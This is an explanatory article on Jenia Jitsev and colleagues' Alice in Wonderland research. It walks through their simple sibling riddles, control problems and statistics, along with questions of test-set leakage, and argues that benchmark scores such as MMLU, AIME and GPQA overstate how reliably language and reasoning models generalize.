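# Jenia Jitsev's critique of benchmark scores and reasoning claims for frontier AI models

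## The argument and the Alice test that started it

Companies that release language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually support their claims about them with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed and mostly public sets of test problems used to compare models. Developers and users commonly take a high score as a sign that a model can generalize, meaning that it can solve problems that were not in its training data, including new instances of a familiar kind. Jenia Jitsev, a machine learning researcher in Germany, argues that the scores overstate this ability.

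Jitsev heads the Scalable Learning & Multi-Purpose AI Lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. He is also co-founder and Scientific Director of LAION, a non-profit that publishes open AI datasets and models, according to *Jenia Jitsev*, a profile by Helmholtz, the German research association to which Jülich belongs. LAION's *The network* lists him as "Scientific Lead / Founder". Much of his research concerns scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train larger ones on more data, so he builds the kind of models he criticizes.

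Jitsev made the argument in two papers with Marianna Nezhurina, Lucia Cipolina-Kun and Mehdi Cherti. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2024) first set it out in a June 2024 preprint, and *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) presented it in a journal. Nezhurina discovered the original test problem and ran the first experiments. Jitsev led the project, created several of the later problems and ran a large share of the tests.

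### From benchmark scores to generalization

People judge whether a model generalizes mostly by its scores on problems it has supposedly never seen. The four authors argue that a model that understands how to solve a problem should also do about equally well on every version with the same structure and difficulty, especially when the problem is easy. They gave an easy problem to the leading models of the time, and some models' success rates ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 as small numbers in the text changed. The same models had high scores on much harder benchmarks. The authors conclude that those scores are misleading evidence of generalization, and they suspect that test-set leakage (test problems, or close copies, in the training data) accounts for part of the gap.

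Five benchmarks recur in the dispute:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic in the form of word problems.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from a larger collection of high school competition mathematics.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong US high school students whose yearly papers double as a test for models.
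- GPQA: graduate-level science questions, written so that a web search does not readily give the answer.

Nezhurina and colleagues place MMLU, GSM8K and MATH-500 at up to advanced high school level, AIME at olympiad level and GPQA at graduate level, while their own problem is at elementary school level.

### The problem and its four variations

The test is called the Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem. Its template reads: "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters ..." Each brother's sisters are Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. It is easy to forget Alice and answer M. The solution assumes that all the children have the same parents, as most people would when reading the problem.

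A controlled variation uses the same template with different numbers. The main experiments used four variations, all with N and M no larger than 7.

| Variation | Brothers (N) | Sisters (M) | Comes first in the text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | brothers | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | sisters | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | sisters | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | brothers | 2 |

The authors gave the models each variation with several different prompts, because wording can affect a model's performance. The STANDARD prompt asked for a solution and a final answer in a set format that a program could read. THINKING also told the model to think carefully and double-check its path to the solution, and THINKING v2, a near-copy, added the words "step by step". RESTRICTED allowed only the final answer, leaving no room for written reasoning. The authors also checked weak models' correct answers by hand and corrected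 the record for the few that came from entirely wrong reasoning.

Models choose their words partly at random, so one answer means little. The authors collected at least 30 trials for every combination of model, variation and prompt, and 60 for the GPT-4 results described below. The correct response rate p is the number of right answers divided by the number of trials n, and its standard error is

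√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.5 and n = 60, the standard error is √(0.25/60), or about 0.065. With 30 trials it is about 0.091. If a model has a true rate of 0.5 on two variations, each run 60 times, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is √2 × 0.065, or about 0.091, so chance will seldom produce a gap wider than 0.18. A swing from near 0 to near 1 is around ten standard errors. The probability that a model with a true rate of 0.5 gives three or fewer right answers in 60 trials is about three in 100 trillion.

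The formula is unreliable at the extremes, where it gives an error of exactly 0 for a model that never succeeds. No right answers in 60 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.05, but that discrepancy is far too small to matter for swings of this size.

### What the models of 2024 did

Three models stood out. Averaged over the four variations and the STANDARD, THINKING and THINKING v2 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correct response rate of 0.589, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 0.507 and the older GPT-4 0.480, as Nezhurina and colleagues report. Every other model in that comparison stayed below 0.4 and most were far lower, including well-known ones from Meta, Mistral AI, Google and Alibaba. (Slightly different averages are in circulation, with GPT-4o above 0.6, because the 2024 preprint also counted the RESTRICTED prompt.)

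A model that picked a number between 0 and 10 at random, using only the fact that the answer must be small, would be right about a tenth of the time. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore suggest treating any success rate around or below 0.1 as no better than guessing. Some of the models that scored 0, however, made a consistent error instead of guessing. On variation 3, where the answer is 5, the most common response even from strong models was 4, the number of Alice's sisters without Alice, so taking the majority answer over many attempts, a standard technique for unreliable models, would select the wrong answer.

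The argument depends more on fluctuations, meaning large differences in the rate of correct answers between variations, than on averages. GPT-4 was almost never right on variation 3 and almost always right on variation 4, whether the prompt was STANDARD, THINKING or RESTRICTED. Its average of 0.480 is therefore a poor guide to its performance on either variation.

Given a version in which Alice has four brothers and one sister, Meta's Llama 3 70B called the problem a classic lateral thinking puzzle, counted Alice as her own sister and concluded that each brother has one sister. On variation 3, Claude 3 Opus answered that the brother must have as many sisters as Alice has, and said it had double-checked the logic. Yet on a version with three brothers and three sisters, the same model corrected its initial omission of Alice and answered four. It could solve the problem, but not reliably. When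 asked how confident they were, the models mostly expressed high certainty even in wrong answers, and requests to reconsider seldom led them to the right one.

Two further experiments in the 2024 preprint changed things that should not matter. Adding 60 to every number, so that Alice has 63 brothers and 66 sisters, lowered the average for most models. Adding the sentence "Alice is female", which the word "she" already makes clear, raised the averages, especially for Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B. The fluctuations remained in both experiments.

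### The mismatch with MMLU

These results look odd next to the models' benchmark scores. Command R+, which Cohere advertised for business use, scored 0.76 on MMLU but never solved the Alice problem in several hundred attempts. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on MMLU and more than 90 percent on GSM8K, but close to 0 on AIW. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model's MMLU score does not predict whether it will fail on a simple problem, and that ranking models by MMLU score does not work either.

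There is good evidence that MMLU scores failed to predict performance on AIW. A buyer who knew only that a model scored 0.8 on MMLU would not have expected it to fail a children's riddle. The point about ranking seems overstated, because the three models that did best on AIW also had the highest MMLU scores in the comparison (0.89 for GPT-4o, 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.86 for GPT-4). MMLU did compress the differences below them, where a gap of a few hundredths could accompany the difference between solving AIW about half the time and hardly ever solving it.

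Much of MMLU tests knowledge of particular subjects, and a model can answer many law or biology questions correctly and still miscount Alice's family. The mismatch therefore undercuts an assumption people often make without noticing, that a model that succeeds on hard problems will be reliable on easier ones. It does not show that the scores are wrong as measures of what MMLU tests.

### What the control problems rule out

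A failure on AIW could have a dull cause. Perhaps the models misread the numbers, or do not know how siblings work. To check, the authors kept the opening of the template and swapped the question for an easier one, which gave three control problems:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" The answer is N, already in the text. A model needs to see that Alice and her sisters have the same brothers, but it needs no arithmetic.
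- "How many siblings does Alice have?" The answer is N + M, so this tests whether the model can pick the right sum and carry it out.
- "How many girls are there in total?" The answer is M + 1, as in the original. The model has to infer from "she" that Alice is a girl and count her in.

They chose the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2. A model that had trouble producing a "5", for example, would have shown it here too. With 60 trials per variation, most models, including Command R+, scored close to 1 on all three controls, and the strong fluctuations mostly vanished. Difficulty reading the text, understanding basic family relations or doing small sums therefore cannot by itself explain the AIW results.

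Nezhurina and colleagues had an independent reason to expect this. All four variations require the same steps, so a model that couldn't perform one of those steps would fail every variation. GPT-4 solved variation 4, which shows that it could perform every necessary step at least in that case.

### How far the inference holds

The authors infer from the controls that models fail to recognize the same problem structure across its instances, which they call a hallmark of failure to generalize. This inference goes a little beyond what the controls show, since they check the steps one at a time and AIW requires them in combination. The model has to move to the brother's point of view, see that Alice belongs among his sisters, and then add. The question about girls comes closest to testing this, but the word "girls" prompts the model to count Alice, while "Alice's brother" draws attention away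 from her. A model might manage each step alone but miss one when it has to combine them. The effect of "Alice is female" is some evidence for this, because a reminder of Alice's sex should not have helped models that never lost track of it. On that reading the deficit is still real, but it may be narrower than a general inability to infer structure.

The variations also change more than the numbers, despite the description "only the numbers change". As the table shows, some mention the brothers first and others the sisters, and GPT-4's highest and lowest scores came from variations with different orders. Word order could explain part of the swing but is unlikely to explain all of it. In the experiment with "Alice is female", GPT-4o scored close to 1 on variations 2 and 4 and much lower on 1 and 3, although each pair includes one text of either order. The pairs differ in the make-up of the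 family, with brothers outnumbering sisters in 2 and 4 and sisters outnumbering brothers in 1 and 3. Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o also fluctuated on a sister problem, AIW Extended, in which the order never changes. The order of mention is as irrelevant to the answer as the number of brothers, so if it did turn out to matter, the paper would be wrong about the cause of the fluctuations but its conclusion about robustness would still hold.

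In variation 3, Alice has only one brother, so a model that wrongly adds up all the siblings gets 1 + 4 = 5, which happens to be correct. This coincidence may explain why Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, got nearly all of its average score from this variation. GPT-4 still failed on it.

Temperature is a more serious problem for interpreting the size of the effect. This setting controls how strongly sampling favors the model's most likely next word, and the trials ran at 0.1, which favors it heavily. Temperature T raises the odds between two candidate words to the power 1/T, here the tenth power. Suppose a single word decides the answer, and the model gives the right word a probability of 60 percent and the wrong word 40 percent. The odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and the model is right 98 percent of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, it is right 2 percent of the time. A modest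 change in the model's probabilities between two variations can therefore appear as a jump in accuracy from near 0 to near 1.

Unless the prompt is RESTRICTED, real answers contain many words and many such choices, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Nezhurina and colleagues state that control runs with other settings did not change the main pattern. Temperature is therefore unlikely to cause the fluctuations, though it may well enlarge them. If a model favors the wrong answer for one version of Alice's family and the right answer for another, its answer still depends on something irrelevant.

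The test's largest limitation is that its variations lack diversity, which the authors concede. Four versions of one riddle and a handful of related riddles are enough to refute the claim that a model solves simple problems reliably, but they show little about how often similar failures occur elsewhere.

### From "breakdown" to "deficits"

The wording of the claim has become more careful over time. The title of the 2024 preprint referred to a "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in state-of-the-art models. Later that year, a version titled *Alice in Wonderland* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had "Severe Generalization and Basic Reasoning Deficits" in its subtitle. The title of the journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, refers to "generalization deficits" but not reasoning deficits. The journal abstract attributes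 the deficit to "most" leading models, while the preprint abstract attributed it to "all".

The newer wording fits the evidence better. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 sometimes solved the problem with fully correct reasoning, and the preprint acknowledged, despite its stark title, that reasoning was not entirely absent. "Complete breakdown" suits Command R+, but GPT-4's results were striking for their inconsistency. The body of the journal version keeps some of the older tone and still describes a "severe function breakdown" on AIW.

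The stronger version reached the public. In a Jülich press release of July 2024, which the Helmholtz Association republished as *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown*, the four authors called for an "urgent re-assessment" of what language models can do, and for benchmarks able to catch such failures. In the preprint, they argued that models without robust basic reasoning are "inherently unsafe", since users would struggle to spot similar errors on real tasks whose answers are harder to check than Alice's. Jitsev said in the press release that discussions and inquiries about the paper were overwhelming the team, and asked for follow-up research into "how and why the basic reasoning in the current models breaks".

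## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the question of leaked test problems

Nezhurina and colleagues made the AIW problem public in May 2024 and released their preprint in June. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 20 June. In an updated preprint that July, Nezhurina and colleagues reported that the new model solved the four AIW variations almost every time, with a correct response rate of 1 on all but one. Claude 3 Opus, previously Anthropic's strongest model, had solved them about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well on a version that replaced Alice with Bob.

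Jitsev and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained on their problem, though Anthropic might simply have built a better model. They wrote a new problem to find out.

### AIW Extended

The new problem, AIW Extended, splits the information between two people. In one instance, Alice and Bob are siblings, she has three sisters, he has six brothers, and the model has to say how many brothers she has. The answer is seven, because Bob's six brothers are also Alice's brothers and Bob is another. Her sisters are irrelevant. The easy mistake is to answer six, which leaves out Bob, just as the usual wrong answer to AIW leaves out Alice. As with the control problems, the four main instances have the same answers as AIW.

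Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on AIW Extended, with low correct response rates that Nezhurina and colleagues describe as a collapse. They had not shown the problem to anyone before Anthropic released the model. A model that solves AIW by working out who is whose sibling should also cope with AIW Extended. The results instead fit a model that learned AIW from examples, which could do well on the original and close copies but fail when the family is described differently. Nezhurina and colleagues hypothesize that AIW problems had leaked into Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data.

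Their own results complicate the leakage explanation. In the July preprint, every model they tested scored lower on AIW Extended than on AIW, including Claude 3 Opus, whose score collapsed. Leakage of AIW cannot explain that model's drop, because Anthropic released it in March 2024, before AIW was public.

AIW Extended is therefore probably harder for language models, even though the authors consider the two problems highly similar. One possible reason is that it gives one number for Alice and the other for Bob, while the original gives both for Alice. If it is harder, a model that had improved without training on leaked problems could also have done very well on AIW and badly on AIW Extended. The drop is steeper for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for Claude 3 Opus, but mainly because Sonnet scored higher on AIW. The comparison is good evidence that near-perfect results on AIW overstated the model's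 grasp of sibling problems, but much weaker evidence of a leak.

### Leaking the test on purpose

Nobody outside Anthropic could retrain Claude without the AIW problems to see what changed. The authors instead added AIW problems to the training of a model they could train themselves, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest in a series from Meta. Its correct response rate was initially near 0 on all four AIW variations. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued the finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, which combined problems generated from the AIW template with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses.

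Afterwards the model scored close to 1 on most AIW variations and high on the version with Bob, but it still performed poorly on AIW Extended. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that these results resemble Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

The generated examples deliberately included the same four variations that the authors later used as the test, so the high score on AIW is no surprise. The result on the Bob version is more informative because it shows that the training carried over to a change of name but not to a rearranged family. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) distinguishes exact duplicates of a test problem from semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in other words. It uses "shallow generalization" for gains that go beyond memorizing the test but fall short of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Llama's success with Bob looks like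 a small example of this.

The experiment shows that leakage is sufficient to produce the pattern, but not that it happened at Anthropic. It also provides little evidence of how the same examples would affect a much larger model, which might learn more from them and pass AIW Extended as well. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and the smallest models tested scored near 0 on both problems to begin with, so its failure on AIW Extended after fine-tuning mostly means that its performance on that problem had not changed.

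Distinguishing a leak from real but narrow improvement would require a model that had learned to solve AIW without seeing it. If that model also failed AIW Extended, then solving AIW but failing AIW Extended would be much weaker evidence of a leak. Claude 3 Opus partly fits, because it solved AIW about half the time without having seen it but failed AIW Extended.

Jitsev and co-authors became more confident about the leakage explanation between the two papers. In July 2024 they raised it only as a possibility. By January 2026, with the fine-tuning experiment added, they presented it as their hypothesis about Claude, though the conclusion of the journal version still calls it "one possible explanation".

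### Could AIW have reached Claude in time?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out between three and seven weeks after AIW was published. Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of text, which takes months, and then post-train it on smaller sets of examples that shape how it answers. A riddle published in May would have come very late for pretraining. Post-training is the likelier route, because developers can add examples until shortly before a release. When discussing AIW itself, the authors do not specify which stage was involved.

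The AIW prompts were easy to obtain because a public dataset, *aiw prompts*, contains them with their correct answers. The responses collected from models are also public. A leak would not require cheating. A developer who reads about an embarrassing failure may reasonably add similar problems to the training data, and that would be enough to spoil the test. But this is speculation. The journal version contains no response from Anthropic and no direct evidence that AIW was in Anthropic's training data.

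The model may also have learned from older riddles. Nezhurina and colleagues started from math olympiad tasks for children aged seven to ten and looked for something even simpler, so similar problems existed before AIW was written. When Llama 3 70B called AIW a classic lateral thinking puzzle, it may have been drawing on some of them. In that case, a model could have trained on semantic duplicates of AIW even if AIW itself never leaked.

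Developers of earlier models also had access to older riddles, yet most of those models failed. For this explanation to hold, Anthropic would have had to use more of the riddles or train on them more effectively. It would then be hard to separate contamination from ordinary learning, since children also get better at riddles by practicing on similar problems.

One result, on a harder problem about cousins called AIW+, suggests real improvement. In the problem's first variation, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces, and her father's brother has two sons and five nephews and nieces. Both counts of nephews and nieces include Alice and her two siblings, so she has 6 − 3 = 3 cousins on her mother's side and 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 on her father's, or seven in total.

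Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved AIW+ at an average rate of about 0.4 across six variations. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus stayed below 0.2, and three large open-weight models were around 0.1 or lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate also lacked the strong fluctuations seen elsewhere. By the paper's own standard, that is a sign of generalization, even if 0.4 is modest.

Nezhurina and colleagues caution that exposure to AIW tasks in post-training could also explain this result, because the model appeared after the first public version of AIW. The 2024 preprint did include an AIW+ problem, but that problem described a different family and used a single set of numbers, with the answer 5. Remembering it would not give a model the answers to six new variations, which range from 2 to 7, though training on many similar problems might. Some real improvement seems likely, and a leak of the original AIW problem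 remains plausible but unproven.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic could settle much of this by searching its training data for AIW. Outsiders cannot check directly because they don't have the data, and the problem extends well beyond one riddle. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 models and found that only nine came with a report of how far their training data overlapped with the test data. Oren, Meister and colleagues, in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, describe pretraining datasets as the companies' "secret sauce" and call for a way to audit closed models. They note that existing public claims and rule-of-thumb tests for contamination offered no proof.

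Jitsev and his co-authors are therefore cautious about closed models. If a closed model solves a problem that was public before its release, an outsider cannot tell whether it worked out the answer or had already learned it. They report good results for OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini on other AIW problems, but again warn that contamination "cannot be excluded".

Publishing a model's weights does not remove the difficulty, because checking for leaked problems requires access to the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's series, has public weights and appeared in July 2024, two months after AIW. It also scored much higher on AIW than on AIW Extended, and Jitsev and co-authors raise the same suspicion about it.

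### Do successes count?

A defender of the closed models could object that the test is unfair, because failure on an AIW problem counts as evidence of a generalization deficit while success may be the result of leakage. If no result can count in a model's favor, the claim that closed models generalize poorly cannot be refuted. That would be a problem for authors who cite the philosopher Karl Popper and want benchmarks built on his principle of falsifiability.

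Some asymmetry in how passes and failures are weighed is justified, because leakage usually raises scores and seldom lowers them. Suppose a model that can solve a problem passes the test 95 percent of the time, while a model that cannot solve it passes only if the problem has leaked. If the problem is public and the chance of a leak is one half, a pass is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as likely from the able model as from the unable one, and a failure is 0.5/0.05 = 10 times as likely from the unable model. A failure should therefore change an observer's mind more than a pass does, though a pass is still some evidence of ability.

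For an unpublished problem with a 5 percent chance of a leak, both ratios are 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a pass is as informative as a failure. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how unpublished variants answer the objection by making success informative again.

Failures also need checking, because the test may be at fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems from that public programming benchmark. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these problems consistently in 64 attempts, and reviewers found material flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4 percent of them. A failure on AIW is much less likely to be the test's fault, because the problem is short and the control problems rule out several causes other than weak reasoning.

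The authors do not always apply the same caution. They treat o1-preview's results as robust problem solving when showing that o1-mini is weaker, but as possibly contaminated when comparing reasoning models in general. Both readings are defensible, but accepting the first means accepting that a closed model can pass.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, has tested models on a larger variant of a public benchmark. According to Discover Magazine's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims*, its researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,250 questions modeled on GSM8K, and never published it. They matched the two sets on human solve rates, the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. Many models did significantly worse on the new set. The matching makes such a drop easier to interpret than Claude's drop on AIW Extended, for which the authors offer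 no comparable measurements of difficulty. Equal scores on both sets would have been some evidence that a model wasn't relying on leaked problems.

Once researchers describe an unpublished variant in a paper, developers can train on it. Testing a closed model can also expose a variant, since it generally means sending the problems to the company's servers. When Nezhurina and colleagues moved on to reasoning models, they dropped both AIW and AIW Extended from their main comparison because recent models might have been trained on them.

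Open training data offers a more durable check, and it can also count in a model's favor, as one result from Jitsev and colleagues shows. The developers of s1.1-32B fine-tuned a model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series on about 1,000 examples of written-out reasoning unrelated to AIW, and it became much better at AIW problems. Alibaba has not published the original training data, so AIW problems could be hidden there, but the starting model had the same data and did much worse. Jitsev and colleagues accept the gain as a real improvement.

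## Olympiad-level claims: NuminaMath, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1

s1.1-32B's gain on AIW problems comes from a larger set of experiments that also tested models with much stronger reputations. From mid-2024, developers released models specialized in mathematics, and then reasoning models, which they train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. High scores on contest problems encouraged people to believe that these models could solve olympiad mathematics, in which case they should easily solve a riddle for primary school children.

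### NuminaMath-7B

In July 2024 NuminaMath-7B won AIMO, a mathematics competition for AI models, by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-style problems. Many people concluded that the model could handle high school olympiad mathematics. Nezhurina and colleagues gave it each of the four AIW variations 100 times, and its correct response rate was close to 0 on all of them. It did far better on the control problems, with some rates close to 1.

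Jitsev and colleagues conclude that NuminaMath can perform the separate steps but fails to infer the structure of the problem. One of their own results weakens this conclusion. NuminaMath's success rate on the control question "How many girls are there in total?" fluctuated strongly between variations. The researchers count this as more evidence of a generalization deficit, but the question is also the control closest to AIW. If NuminaMath can't reliably count Alice among the girls, that may explain some of its failures on AIW.

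The contest problems were private, so test-set leakage is unlikely to explain NuminaMath's win. The model was probably good at contest problems and bad at questions about Alice's family, and its contest score accurately reflected the first skill. As with MMLU, the mistake was to expect the model to do as well on easier problems.

### Three problems for reasoning models

The main comparison of reasoning models used three other problems instead of AIW and AIW Extended. Nezhurina created AIW+, and Jitsev created AIW Friends and Colleague Circles.

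AIW Friends replaces the siblings with friends. In the first variation, Alice has three male friends and six female friends. Everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The question is how many female friends a male friend of Alice has. The answer is seven, the six women plus Alice. The arithmetic is the same as in AIW, and the authors consider the two problems about equally difficult. The risk of leakage is lower than for AIW but not zero, since Nezhurina and colleagues had already mentioned versions that don't involve family in their 2024 preprint.

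AIW+ is the problem about cousins, in which three on the mother's side and four on the father's make seven. In general, Alice has M sisters and N brothers, her mother's childless sister has X nephews and nieces, and her father's brother has Y nephews and nieces and K children of his own. The number of cousins is

(X − (M + N + 1)) + (Y − (M + N + 1) + K).

The term M + N + 1 stands for Alice and her siblings.

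Colleague Circles describes two groups of colleagues, one around Alice and one around Bob. Within each group, everyone is a colleague of everyone else, and only Matilda belongs to both. Alice has three male and M female colleagues, while Bob has one male and two female colleagues. The task is to find how many female colleagues Matilda has.

If M = 6, Alice works with six women, including Matilda. Matilda therefore has six female colleagues in that circle, the other five women and Alice. Bob's two female colleagues are Matilda and one other woman, who brings Matilda's total to seven. The answer is always M + 1, and the six variations differ only in M.

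The authors intended AIW+ and Colleague Circles to be harder than AIW, though still far below olympiad level.

### o1-mini and o1-preview

OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1-mini outperformed o1-preview on AIME and on coding tasks. OpenAI researcher Jason Wei called o1-mini "the most surprising research result I've seen in the past year" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Some people speculated that o1-mini could match or beat o1-preview at problem solving in general.

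The two models ranked the other way round on the AIW problems. According to Nezhurina and colleagues, o1-mini already showed some weakness on AIW and fluctuated more on AIW Extended. On AIW+, its correct response rate collapsed to well below 0.2 on most variations, worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model. o1-preview's rate stayed near 1 on every variation of all three problems.

The comparison between o1-preview and o1-mini is one of the cleaner ones in the paper, partly because both models come from the same company and generation. o1-preview also solved every variation of AIW+, so bad wording cannot explain why o1-mini did so poorly.

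*Alice in Wonderland* says its results falsify the claim that o1-mini matches or outperforms o1-preview. The results do refute it as a claim about general problem solving. OpenAI's narrower report about AIME and coding could still be correct, because the AIW experiments measure neither.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled relatives

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented reinforcement learning as a way to develop a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward, for example for a correct final answer. DeepSeek also released distilled models, smaller models trained on a larger model's written reasoning.

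Nezhurina and colleagues compare scores on three standardized benchmarks with the average correct response rate on AIW Friends. The number at the end of most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | AIW Friends | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.698 | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.588 | 0.715 | 0.973 | 0.798 |
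| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 0.537 | 0.652 | 0.945 | 0.700 |
| o1-mini | 0.529 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.636 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 0.150 | 0.490 | 0.891 | 0.417 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 0.107 | 0.491 | 0.928 | 0.555 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 0.070 | 0.537 | 0.900 | 0.690 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.003 | 0.621 | 0.943 | 0.726 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads on all three benchmarks but fails AIW Friends about four times in ten, and its success rate fluctuates strongly between variations. The sharpest contrast is between R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B and s1.1-32B. The distilled model scores higher on every benchmark but almost never solves AIW Friends, which s1.1-32B solves about 70 percent of the time.

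Both models started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled model on 800,000 examples, according to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, compared with about 1,000 for s1.1-32B. The distilled model's lead of 0.079 on AIME is small, equivalent to between two and three of the 30 problems set in 2024. Even if the two models are treated as equal on AIME, a reader could not predict from their scores there that one of them will fail on AIW Friends.

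The authors conclude from these results that standardized reasoning benchmarks are unsuitable for detecting such deficits. MATH-500 does not reveal them, since every model scores at least 0.89, including the four that score 0.15 or lower on AIW Friends. AIME also does not reveal the weakness of OpenThoughts3-7B, which scores 0.690 on AIME and 0.070 on AIW Friends.

GPQA scores match AIW Friends results much better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Apart from R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, every model that scores 0.6 or more on GPQA solves AIW Friends over half the time, and every model that scores lower solves it no more than 15 percent of the time. With only seven models, and with all the low scorers being small, this pattern may reflect little more than model size. Still, the case against GPQA in this comparison depends almost entirely on R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B. However, GPQA scores don't measure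 fluctuations in performance, so they would not reveal that DeepSeek-R1's success depends on the numbers in the problem.

### The score of 0.003

A rate of 0.003 is about one correct answer in 360 trials. A model guessing at random between 0 and 10 would get more than 30 right. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B must be making some consistent error, or something in the test must be causing its answers to count as failures.

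The paper calls the model an exception among the larger reasoning models but does not explain its score. The exception is strange because the 7B model in the same distilled series scores higher, at 0.107, although the paper generally finds that larger models do better. R1-Distilled-Llama-70B, another of DeepSeek's distilled models, reaches 0.537, so distillation on DeepSeek's data does not generally destroy the ability to solve AIW Friends.

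One possible cause is that the models make the familiar mistake of leaving out Alice almost every time. That would be a striking failure and would support the paper's argument.

The cause could also be technical. The authors capped the output of reasoning models at 32,000 or 43,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the low temperature they used, a model can get stuck repeating itself and reach the limit without answering. A model could also fail every time because it writes its answer in the wrong format, although the authors report that all the models they tested followed the formatting instruction.

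Readers can look for these patterns in the raw responses published by Nezhurina and colleagues. Repeated answers of M would suggest the mistake about Alice, while missing answers would suggest a technical fault. Until the cause is clear, this score should not be the main evidence that benchmarks are misleading. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenThoughts3-7B support the same point, though less dramatically.

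### What the new training improved

Jitsev and co-authors concede that reasoning models are better than conventional ones. Averaged over AIW Friends, AIW+ and Colleague Circles, most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters or more had correct response rates between 0.3 and 0.6, while even the largest conventional models stayed well below 0.2. o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 0.7. Jitsev and co-authors call reasoning models a promising direction and describe o1-preview as a clear exception to the usual failures.

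DeepSeek-R1 strongly outperforms DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model from which DeepSeek built it, on AIW Friends. This supports the claim by Guo and colleagues that their training improves reasoning. However, R1 remains unreliable, so the AIW results don't support the claim that it solves simple problems dependably.

Nezhurina and colleagues found the fluctuations to the same extent in models trained with reinforcement learning and in models trained only to imitate written-out reasoning. Some of the imitation-trained models, including s1.1-32B, matched or beat DeepSeek-R1 on the harder problems too. For these riddles, a small set of good examples seems to have given much of the benefit.

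### Are the variations equally hard?

Colleague Circles produced the largest fluctuation in a leading reasoning model. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and the authors tested it at its medium setting. Its correct response rate was above 0.9 when Alice had one female colleague (M = 1) but below 0.1 when she had six. With 30 trials on each, that gap is about ten standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. Yet elsewhere the paper describes o3-mini and o1-preview as showing "only weak fluctuations". That description fits o3-mini's high average, but the authors themselves argued, when discussing GPT-4, that a good average can hide near-total failure on one variation.

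The authors designed Colleague Circles after o1-preview had done so well on AIW+, to see whether a harder problem would break it. They report a success rate above 0.8 for M = 1 and below 0.6 for M = 6, and take this as evidence that even the strongest models of the o1 class are not robust. The evidence is thin. At rates of exactly 0.8 and 0.6, with 30 trials each, the standard error of the difference is

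√(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.115.

A gap of 0.2 is then about 1.7 standard errors. The measured gap is somewhat wider, and would exceed two standard errors if it were above about 0.23. But the six variations form fifteen pairs, and the authors chose one with a large gap. If o1-preview had a true rate of 0.7 on every variation, its best and worst results would still differ by about 0.21 on average by chance. More trials could show a real difference, but the measured gap is compatible with o1-preview having the same true rate on every variation.

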